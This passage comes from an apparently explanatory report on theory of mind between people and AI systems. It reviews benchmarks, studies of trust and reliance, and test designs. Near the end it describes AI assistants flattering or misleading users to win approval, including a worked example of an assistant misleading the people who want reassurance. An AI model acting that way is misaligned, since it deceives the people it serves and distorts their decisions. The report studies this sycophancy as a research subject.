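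Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. In one route-planning scenario, reserving two advisers' routes has a slightly lower initial cost than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but the model then learns only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later choices and lowers the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower initial cost in 14 of 15 such scenarios.

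Better estimates of a partner's reliability would not fix all of these errors. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. A system needs to estimate a teammate's reliability and work out what that implies for its next decision. The simulated partners follow stated rules, so the test doesn't measure how well the models would judge real people, or how people would react to a system that kept checking their work.

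### What people believe about the AI

In mutual theory of mind, people also model the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied whether people who do this benefit more from its help. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024.

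People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly when they worked alone. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. Llama was right only 39% of the time by itself, so people were not simply copying its answers. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In separate experiments, people saw an AI's advice but could not discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

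The researchers separately estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI. The two abilities were only moderately correlated, at 0.34. To find out what made some people better at working with AI, they had language models score each person's prompts for signs of theory of mind, such as considering what the AI knew and adapting the prompt to it. On 120 conversations, these scores agreed with human ratings at 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

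People with higher scores were more accurate with AI, but not clearly more accurate alone. For someone with a score of zero, the estimated effect of AI help was close to zero (−0.07 on a log-odds scale), but the 95% interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. For a person who gets 55.5% right alone, that means accuracy with AI could be anywhere from about 35% to about 72%. The study therefore found no measurable benefit at a score of zero, but it doesn't rule out one roughly as large as the average benefit of working with Llama.

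Riedl and Weidmann's study also doesn't show that theory of mind causes the benefit. They did not change how people thought about the AI, and they measured theory of mind from the same kind of prompts that produced the AI's answers. A clear, detailed prompt may get a better answer whether or not its writer considered what the AI knew.

Riedl and Weidmann tried to reduce this problem by controlling for the length, readability and spelling of prompts, among other things. They also calculated each person's usual theory of mind score from their prompts on other questions. The link between theory of mind and better AI answers remained, and the same person tended to get better answers on questions where their prompts showed more theory of mind than usual. This makes it less likely that general experience with AI explains the result. But people may also write more thoughtful prompts on questions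 that interest them, and Riedl and Weidmann accept that other differences between users could be responsible.

To test the causal claim, researchers could tell a random half of users what information the AI has and where it tends to fail, then compare how much the two groups gain from its help. If the informed group gained more, an AI system could explain these things to users itself, starting with whatever they seem to misunderstand.

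## Testing whether the model of the person is accurate and used

Riedl and Weidmann measured how well people model an AI, but most research in this area measures how well AI systems model people. There are four main kinds of test, each more demanding than the last.

Maya's assistant, which moved her to the 9:40 train and emailed her about it, could be tested in all four ways. It could answer a question about a story in which someone misses an email, predict when Maya will leave home, change that prediction when it learns that she opened the email, or tell her about the new train if she doesn't know. Only the last helps Maya, but most published scores come from the first.

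### False-belief stories

Large language models can pass written versions of the Sally and Ann test, but researchers disagree about what this means. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) point out that the models saw many similar stories in training, so they may be relying on the familiar structure and wording. In 2023 Tomer Ullman reported that trivial changes to such stories made language models fail. If Ann's box is made of glass, for example, Sally will see the marble when she comes back, but a model that has learned the usual ending will still answer "the basket". Qian and colleagues' hand-written rules can completely solve at least one test set because it is so regular.

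Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, arrive at their answers. They found one group of components that tracks whether a description differs from the current state of the world, and a later group that retrieves the answer. The same process handled stories about out-of-date photographs, which don't involve anyone's beliefs, and even problems that weren't written in ordinary language. Passing the task therefore doesn't require a mechanism specific to minds.

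This matters less for design than it might seem, because Maya's assistant does need to keep an outdated belief separate from the facts. It also has to find out what Maya has read and decide what to do about it.

Raising a model's story scores may not make it a better assistant, which is a reason to doubt that the scores measure something useful. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that raise these scores, two based on prompting and two on further training, with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. None significantly improved results when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding or editing. Overall accuracy on the question-answering tasks changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 percentage points.

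The methods helped more with emotional support. On one set of counselling conversations, the two prompting methods raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58. However, further training lowered Llama's ratings for ethics by as much as 0.4. When 100 people chatted with the different versions and ranked their replies, they showed no significant preference. Both base models are from 2024, and a stronger model might use the same methods better.

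### Predicting what a person does next

Predicting a real person's next move is a harder test because the answer doesn't follow a familiar plot. *DRACULA* (2026) asked language models to predict which actions users would want an AI research assistant to carry out. The models did little better than random guessing. Adding the users' stated intentions and expertise to the record of their past choices hardly helped.

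*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) trained a separate model for each of 20 people. These models predicted what a person would do next on their computer significantly better than general models did. Some people were much more predictable than others, so an average score can hide poor predictions for some people.

Prediction scores also need a baseline. If a doctor accepts nine in ten of a system's diagnoses, a program that always predicts "accept" will be right 90% of the time without modelling the doctor.

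*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising to test inferring a mental state separately from predicting what follows from it. In the first task, 14 models read part of a conversation and chose the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how far they trusted the other person. Most models were right at least 80% of the time, though they had particular difficulty with trust. In the second task, the models saw only a description of the speaker's mental state and had to pick the continuation of the conversation that fitted it. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

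The second task is artificial, since an assistant would normally have the conversation, and scores rose steadily as the researchers restored more of it. The questions were also hard for people. The researchers discarded almost half of them during checking, though a professional counsellor answered a sample of 20 correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's score shows that not all language models have this weakness.

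Even a correct prediction leaves the reason for the person's behaviour open, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies.

### Changing one fact

Testers can learn more about why a system made a prediction by changing one fact and keeping everything else the same. For example, whether Maya opened the email should affect the system's inference, but whether the company running the assistant earns more from a later train should not.

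Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Mind or Message?* to audit 160 negotiations between language models. The models negotiated job offers and supplier contracts, each covering five issues. Each side had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it, so the researchers knew its exact priorities. They then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a language model 2,880 sets of questions about them, changing one thing at a time. In the main comparison, the model answering the questions was an outsider to the negotiation with its own points table, and the researchers changed only that table.

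| What the researchers changed | How often the reader named the negotiator's top priority |
|---|---|
| The reader's own priorities: same as the negotiator's, or opposed | 66.6% or 51.6% |
| The negotiator's tone: assertive or accommodating | 52.5% or 47.2% |
| The negotiator's label: senior or junior | 52.8% or 52.8% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the reader learned something from the transcripts. But it also attributed its own priorities to the negotiator, which made it more accurate when the negotiator happened to share them. Its stated confidence was little help in spotting errors, averaging 0.54 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for people whose preferences match the system's and those whose preferences oppose them. A test in which most preferences match will make a system look better at reading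 people than it is.

An important limit of the audit is that a single model, which the paper does not name, answered all the questions. When asked what the other side believed about its priorities, the model matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though such beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than they understand what the other side is thinking. But the same model gave both answers from the same transcript, and the answers may have matched simply for that reason.

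The deals don't depend on these questions. The negotiators reached agreement 96% of the time, but on the one issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, they missed it in 77% of deals. A random deal that both sides would accept does about as well as the ones they negotiated. Anyone reading the polite transcripts would probably think the negotiations had gone well.

Rocca and colleagues varied who knew what and tested whether this changed a model's choice. Two copies of a model each play a person with a given profession. They see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. For a chef and a gardener, the words might be "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "music".

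- If both know each other's profession, they should pick "herbs", which suits them both.
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should pick "spade". The gardener has no reason to think of cooking, and the chef should realise this.
- If neither knows, both should pick "music", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected almost every time in the first two cases, but struggled in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. In the second case, most other models succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, usually because the informed player ignored the fact that the other lacked the information. This resembles the error in the negotiations, where the reader's own position distorted its view of someone else's. However, most of the other models were small (up to 31 billion parameters), and each model played only ten scenarios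 per case. Each model also played with a copy of itself, which may be easier to predict than a person.

### Acting on the inference

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they measure the wrong ability. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do or reporting what they believe, from functional theory of mind, which is responding well to a particular partner. Psychologists can usually test people for the literal kind and assume the functional kind, because someone who knows what another person will do normally uses that knowledge. Language models may not use it, and can give one answer when asked about a partner but act as if they had given another.

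Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by the distance between predicted and actual behaviour. For functional theory of mind, they use regret, which is how much reward the agent loses by not responding in the best way:

regret = Σ (reward from the best response − reward received)

The sum runs over all rounds. In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, and random play has a regret of about 1 point per round.

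| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 could predict that the opponent would play rock again, but it chose moves almost at random. Random play is a poor response to an opponent who always plays rock, though it is sensible against an unknown one.

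These language models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The game is also a narrow test of theory of mind because the opponent has no beliefs, and a program that only counts past moves does well. Riemer and colleagues accept that an agent can respond well without explicitly modelling its partner's mind. Their main argument holds even if newer models do much better, because a good score on belief questions cannot show that a system uses its answers.

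*SimpleToM*, a set of short stories by Gu and colleagues, shows a similar gap. According to Yadav and colleagues, leading models reliably inferred what a character knew but often failed to predict what the character would do as a result. Such a model would say that Maya hasn't heard about the 9:40 train, then predict that she will plan her morning around it.

### Household tasks that require acting on beliefs

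The benchmark *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tests both abilities on the same 300 tasks, in which two or more AI agents work together in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. To succeed, the agents have to work out who needs to know what. At the end, each agent also answers questions about what another agent knows.

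In one task, a picture frame had to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Only one agent knew which cabinet, but it could not enter the kitchen and could send only one message. It worked on other things for 15 turns before sending that message. By then, another agent had guessed the cabinet, and a third had put the frame on the wrong one.

An agent could also fail such a task because it can't find the kitchen. As a control, Juneja and colleagues first ran every task with all secrets shared among the agents, and rejected any task the agents still failed. Without this step, 51% of the generated tasks would have been physically impossible. The control shows that each remaining task can be done with full information, but not that every model tested later had the practical skills to do it.

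The researchers ran each task three times. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models succeeded at any task in all three runs, while the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first score requires success in all three runs and the second is an average over single runs. The table uses single runs for both.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
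|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini-Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6% | 5% | 6% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11% | 22% | 3% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3% | 0% | 8% | 37% |

(The last three models have some missing runs, which count as failures.)

The models completed about 5% of the hard tasks but answered 45% of the questions about them, a large gap. On the standard tasks, there was no consistent gap, and both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering.

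The way the researchers made the hard tasks helps to explain this. An AI agent wrote new tasks using earlier ones as examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set, were tasks that GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed to complete. Using more failed tasks as examples lowers the scores for acting but not necessarily the scores for answering. Average accuracy on the belief questions rose from 19% on the standard tasks to 45% on the hard ones. This process is good for finding weaknesses, but it creates part of the gap between acting and answering, so scores on the hard tasks don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

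The sample is also smaller than it looks. Juneja and colleagues report 150 tasks in each set, but their percentages and margins of error fit about 40 tasks, each run three times.

The published results cover only these seven models, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at acting on what they know about a partner. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always chose well in Chu and Huang's scenarios, although the prompts spelled out the rules and costs. Current models may therefore no longer score zero on the hard tasks.

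The failures remain useful as a list of things to check. In a sample of 40 failed runs, the researchers traced 37 to poor coordination rather than trouble with the simulator. Agents kept back facts that others needed, did their part without telling anyone, sent scarce messages to the wrong recipient, or asked partners to work in rooms they couldn't enter. Maya's assistant makes a similar mistake if it changes her train without checking that she knows.

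### Whether simulated users can replace people

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. This can test how well a system models people only if the simulated users form and change beliefs as people do.

In July 2026, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues tested whether language models can simulate how people update their beliefs, in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Six language models simulated each participant, using the person's demographic details, personality and starting view.

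Five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction, but this is a weak standard because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The models' predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. The predicted views changed more often than people's actual views did, but by smaller amounts, and were too often neutral. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

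The simulations failed without the person's real starting view. Demographic and personality details were not enough to produce realistic starting views and did not consistently make the simulations more accurate. Simulated users in a trust experiment would therefore need starting beliefs taken from real people. Even then, an explanation or warning might appear to work on more people than it does, because simulated users change their minds so readily.

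Simulated users also make an assistant's work easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who tended to be polite and to give all the details at once. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. An agent that receives every detail at the start has little left to infer, so a test with simulated customers misses much of what it should measure about the agent's model of the person.

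Automatic scoring had problems too. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes.

The choice of model to simulate the user can also change an agent's success rate, by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). In that study, simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test that relied on them could miss failures that affect these groups most.

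Simulated users are still useful for trying out many designs cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the systems rank in the same order.

### A test protocol for a deployed assistant

A company testing an assistant like Maya's could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Control what people know.** Recruit volunteers for a booking task and show only half of them the message about the changed train. The testers then know who holds a false belief, and the assistant has to find out.
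2. **Record estimates in advance.** Before each reply, log what the assistant estimates the person believes and what it predicts they will do. Compare its accuracy with that of a program that always predicts the most common action, and report the results for each person as well as the average.
3. **Replay conversations with one change.** The estimate should change if the person opened the message. It should stay the same if the testers change only the person's job title, or tell the assistant to sell upgrades instead of saving the customer money.
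4. **Compare three versions of the assistant.** One has no model of the person, one uses its own estimates, and one receives the person's true beliefs from the testers. Measure how often people get the outcome they wanted. If the versions succeed 60%, 66% and 80% of the time, the estimates provide 6 of the 20 points that perfect knowledge would add. If true beliefs add almost nothing, either the task doesn't need a model of the person or the assistant isn't using it. (Whether people's trust becomes better calibrated needs its own measurement.)
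5. **Repeat each scenario.** Report both the average success rate and the share of scenarios in which the assistant succeeded every time. Write new scenarios for each round, so that a later model cannot have seen them in training.
6. **Check simulations against people.** Use simulated users to cover more scenarios, then repeat some of them with people who differ in dialect, expertise and patience. If the two disagree about which version is best, go with the results from people.

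## Testing whether trust has become better calibrated

An assistant that models its users accurately may still leave them trusting it too much or too little. Testers often ask people how much they trust a system before and after a redesign. A higher score is an improvement only for people who trusted the system too little, but testers often count it as a success. Someone who lets an unreliable robot arm reach for a wine glass, for example, needs to trust it less.

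A trust score also can't be compared directly with a system's accuracy. If a system is right 71% of the time, nobody can say whether a rating of 5 out of 7 is too high. Testers can instead ask people how many of the system's next 100 answers they expect to be right, or check whether ratings fall when the system gets worse. They also need to observe what people do.

### What each measure misses

Operators of automated machinery can use Bonnie Muir's questionnaire to rate how predictable and dependable a system is, how much faith they have that it will cope with future situations, and how much they trust it overall. In experiments with a simulated industrial process, operators' ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. The ratings fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that didn't affect the system's overall performance, so a low score can reflect a harmless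 fault.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust also covers moral trust. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists its 16 items in four groups: reliable (such as "consistent"), capable ("skilled"), sincere ("candid") and ethical ("principled"). The measure suits systems that model people, because a person may think such a system is good at its job and still suspect it of manipulating them.

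The four groups of items may measure only two things. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) tested the measure on 798 people, using scenarios in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse. Scores on each group shifted with the robot's behaviour, but the results fitted two dimensions best, one combining reliable with capable and the other combining ethical with sincere. A second version of the questionnaire has since appeared, but expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) found no test of reliability or validity in the paper that presents it. That paper refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the detail.

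The simplest behavioural measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the AI's estimate that the person moves. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that these measures describe how much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to judge whether they rely on it appropriately. To judge that, researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

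| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Muir's questionnaire | The person's opinion of the system's competence | Whether the opinion is right, what the person does, and moral trust |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Opinions of the system's performance and its morals | Whether the opinions are right, and what the person does |
| Switch rate | How often the person adopts the AI's answer | Whether the answer was right |
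| Over-reliance and under-reliance | How often the person makes each kind of error | Why they made it, and how much harm it did |
| Final accuracy | How many decisions were right | How much of the result was due to the AI's own accuracy |

Most of the behavioural measures require people to give their own answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first, and four showed the advice straight away (some did both). Answering first may make people more careful than they would be in ordinary use, where they can read the AI's answer before thinking about the question.

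### A worked example

Suppose people answer questions with two options, and they disagree with the AI on 100 of them. The AI is right on 60 and the people are right on the other 40. A company then redesigns the AI to explain its answers more persuasively.

| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (60 cases) | 45 | 54 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (40 cases) | 24 | 34 |
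| Switch rate | 69% | 88% |
| Under-reliance | 15 of 60 (25%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Over-reliance | 24 of 40 (60%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Correct final answers | 45 + 16 = 61 | 54 + 6 = 60 |

A company that looked only at the switch rate or under-reliance would call the redesign a success. Judging by final accuracy, the redesign seems to have made no difference, since a change of one answer in 100 could easily be chance. The change would be even harder to see in accuracy over all questions. If the person and the AI also agreed on 300 other questions and were right on 270 of them, total accuracy would fall from 82.8% to 82.5%.

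Before the redesign, people switched to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, a difference of 15 percentage points. Afterwards, the difference was only 5 points, and they got 60 cases right, the same number they would have got by accepting every answer. They had become more willing to accept any answer and worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

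Whether this does harm overall depends on how harmful each error is. Total harm rises from 135 units to 176 if following wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, but falls from 99 to 64 if the reverse is true. Testers should therefore report both error rates, not only their sum, and decide how to weigh them before seeing the results.

The same redesign would look better with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements and people switched at the same rates, the redesign would raise correct answers from 68 to 75. People would still be worse at telling when the AI was wrong, and a later drop in its accuracy would hurt them more.

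### When trust and reliance come apart

Questionnaires and behaviour can give different results because people rely on systems for reasons other than trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, January 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one from a human source and one from an AI, and talked about where they went for help. They trusted teaching assistants more but often avoided asking them, for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it often because it was private and always available. One student called it "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

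Pal and colleagues conclude that students' trust in a source depends on how competent they think it is, while their reliance on it depends on social factors, and that the two may operate independently. Eight interviews can suggest this but not establish it, and the researchers had only students' reports of what they did and preferred, not observations of their coursework. Heavy use of a doubtful source is not necessarily over-reliance, since a student who checks the AI's explanation at 2 AM may be using it sensibly. But if the students' account is typical, correcting their beliefs about an AI tutor's accuracy might not change how often they use it.

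People's accounts of their own reliance may also be wrong. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use language models for subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. It distinguished requests for the AI to interpret, judge, decide or write something for users from requests for help doing these things themselves. Fifty-two people first ranked their own uses, then donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories. A language model classified the 140,834 messages.

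Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent use of AI. Asking the AI to decide was the most common use in the histories but ranked third in people's own reports. When a use that hands judgement to the AI was among a person's actual top three, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other top-three uses. After seeing the analysis, 23 people said they used AI more than they wanted to.

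Some of the mismatch may come from the classification. The language model agreed with each of two human annotators on 72% to 74% of a test sample, and participants may have understood the categories differently. In the survey afterwards, 92% agreed that the analysis reflected their use, but people may accept a plausible report about themselves without being able to check it. The participants were also regular users who had agreed to share their histories.

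The study measured how often people turn to AI for a judgement, but not whether they follow its advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that chat records show what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. Someone might ask whether to leave their job, read a confident "yes" and stay anyway. To measure reliance on personal advice, researchers would need to record what people intended beforehand and what they did afterwards. Even then, researchers could seldom tell whether the advice was right, so over-reliance has no clear definition for such questions.

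### Trust in robots that seem to understand people

Showing people that a robot has theory of mind can increase their trust in it. In *Theory of mind improves human's trust in an iterative human-robot game* (2021), people invested more money in a robot they had seen pass a false-belief test.

Whether that trust was warranted depends on how the robot treats the money. In the usual investment game, a player hands over some money, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. A player who invests 10 units gains 2 if the robot returns 40% of the tripled sum, but loses 2.5 if it returns 25%. Passing a false-belief test shows only that a robot can work out what someone else believes, and a selfish robot could use the same ability to keep more of the player's money. Larger investments are therefore evidence of more trust, but not of better-calibrated trust. If trust were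 better calibrated, people would invest more in robots that return more, and they would rely less on their first impression as they saw what the robot returned.

*When Would You Trust a Robot?* (Mou, Ruocco and colleagues, 2021) shows how people can trust a robot more without good reason. Participants watched a film in which a robot called Pepper either passed or failed a false-belief test. They then chose between two prices for each of 16 household objects. Pepper disagreed about the same eight objects every time, whichever price the person had picked, so its disagreement gave no information about the real price. People who had seen Pepper pass switched to its price 45% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had seen it fail.

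The evidence for this difference is weak. It comes from 29 people, and the reported p-value of 0.047 fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a value just under 0.10. The two groups also gave almost identical answers on the trust questionnaire, although people who had seen Pepper pass rated it more credible.

In *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust*, Rossi, Andriella and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which ratings differed but behaviour did not. At a festival in Barcelona, 123 people played a game with a robot, guessing when books were published. The robot went first, and an actor lied to it about the answer. Depending on the group, the robot noticed the lie or did not, and then gave the right date or a wrong one. Later the participants guessed a date, and the robot told all of them that they were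 wrong.

| What the robot did | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Noticed the lie, gave the right date | 4.9 |
| Missed the lie, gave the right date | 4.5 |
| Noticed the lie, gave a wrong date | 3.8 |
| Missed the lie, gave a wrong date | 2.6 |

About three-quarters of participants changed their answer when the robot told them to, with no significant difference between the groups. Theory of mind appeared to protect trust after an error in the ratings, but participants' behaviour showed no such effect. Even the ratings do not show better calibration, because a robot's ability to detect a liar is poor evidence that it knows the next date when it has just given a wrong one.

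Apparent theory of mind can improve the calibration of trust rather than inflate it. *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) compared three robots that helped people through a maze online: a neutral one, one that explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one that mimicked theory of mind. The third robot made people's trust and decisions match its abilities better. The study could detect this because it compared trust with the robot's abilities.

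### Designing a sound experiment

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated when a system's trustworthiness is what causes it. The usual test is therefore to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether reliance changes too. To test a model of the person, researchers can give some people a reliable system and others an unreliable one, and include the model in half of each. Suppose the switch rates came out as follows:

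| Version of the system | Right 90% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the person | 70% | 60% |
| Model A | 85% | 75% |
| Model B | 80% | 35% |

Model A raises reliance by 15 points whether or not the system is reliable. Model B makes people's reliance depend much more on how reliable the system actually is. Model A would rank first in an experiment that used only the reliable system. Researchers would still need to measure over-reliance and under-reliance in each group.

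Jones and colleagues varied a chatbot's reliability by having it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of four conversations. In a fifth conversation, it argued for the right answer with some people and a wrong one with others, and they measured how much people relied on it. This separates the effect of the chatbot's record from the effect of its being right in that conversation. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors, so if a system never fails during a test, trust that people already had may look like trust the system earned. People adjusted to the chatbot's record only when they got feedback, so a test should give them as much feedback as they would get in ordinary use.

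The comparison system should differ only in its model of the person. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to this in *Tailored to you* (September 2026). They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a survey, and a third had no personal information. People found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the days went by, at much the same rate in all three groups. If the researchers had tested only the version with a memory, they might have credited the memory with this rise.

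Even this comparison had a flaw. After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group, although the version with a memory had no earlier conversation to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain the difference. A stricter comparison would give every version the same instructions but give some another person's profile. If people did equally well with a stranger's profile, the benefit would come from the personal style rather than accurate modelling.

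On the last day, participants looked for unusual uses for a household object, believing that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. The chatbot suggested both plausible and impossible uses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many impossible suggestions they accepted. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no personal information, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The task measures reliance on good and bad suggestions separately, as a calibration test should. But the researchers did not vary how reliable the chatbot was, so the study cannot show whether personalisation makes people's trust match the chatbot's reliability.

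A longer experiment could make the system worse, for instance by lowering its accuracy from 90% to 60% after two weeks, and later restore it. If the system's model of the person helps with calibration, people using the version with that model should cut back sooner after the decline, and return sooner after the recovery, than people using the version without it. Researchers should also follow up with people who drop out, since those who lost trust may be the first to leave. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, about one in ten of the people who finished the first day did not complete all five days, at similar rates in each group.

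A sensible idea can still fail such a test. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five in which it made reliance less appropriate, and six with no clear effect. Nearly all of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so the successes may not carry over to experts working with a real system.

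## When the model of the person is used to please or steer them

A system with an accurate model of what a person believes and wants can use it to correct their mistakes or to tell them what they would like to hear. What its designers reward largely determines which of these it learns to do. If they reward approval, such as a thumbs up or a warm reply, the model helps the system predict when flattery will get that approval.

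### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Suppose people describe a quarrel to an assistant and ask whether they were in the wrong. All of them were. A quarter want reassurance and the rest want an honest answer. With made-up approval rates, the assistant's options compare as follows:

| What the assistant does | Approval from those who want reassurance | Approval from those who want honesty | Average approval |
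|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures everyone | 90% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Tells everyone they were wrong | 50% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Gives each person what they want | 90% | 80% | 82.5% |

An assistant does best by being honest with everyone unless it can tell the two groups apart, in which case it gains ten points by misleading the quarter of people who want reassurance.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models what this does to people's choices. An AI sees some evidence and shades its report towards each user's existing leaning by an amount β. Users who expect shading of β̂ correct for it. For two users who lean in opposite directions, the advice changes the gap between their choices by:

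change in gap = *w* × [2(β − β̂) − original gap]

Here *w* is the weight the two users give the advice. Suppose they start 10 units apart and *w* is 0.5. If the AI shades its reports by 3 units and both users expect this, the gap shrinks to 5. If neither expects it, the gap shrinks only to 8. If the AI shades by 6 units and neither expects it, the gap grows to 11. Calibrated trust in a system therefore includes knowing how much it flatters.

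Approval is only one possible cause of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) lists others, such as a model treating a request for help with an idea as a request for examples that support it. Ordinary human feedback seems to reward flattery only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human judgments comparing replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right.

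AI judges can add to the pressure on models to please users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement; 20 values picked at random had no consistent effect. Developers can check grading criteria for this problem before training.

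### Training on users' reactions

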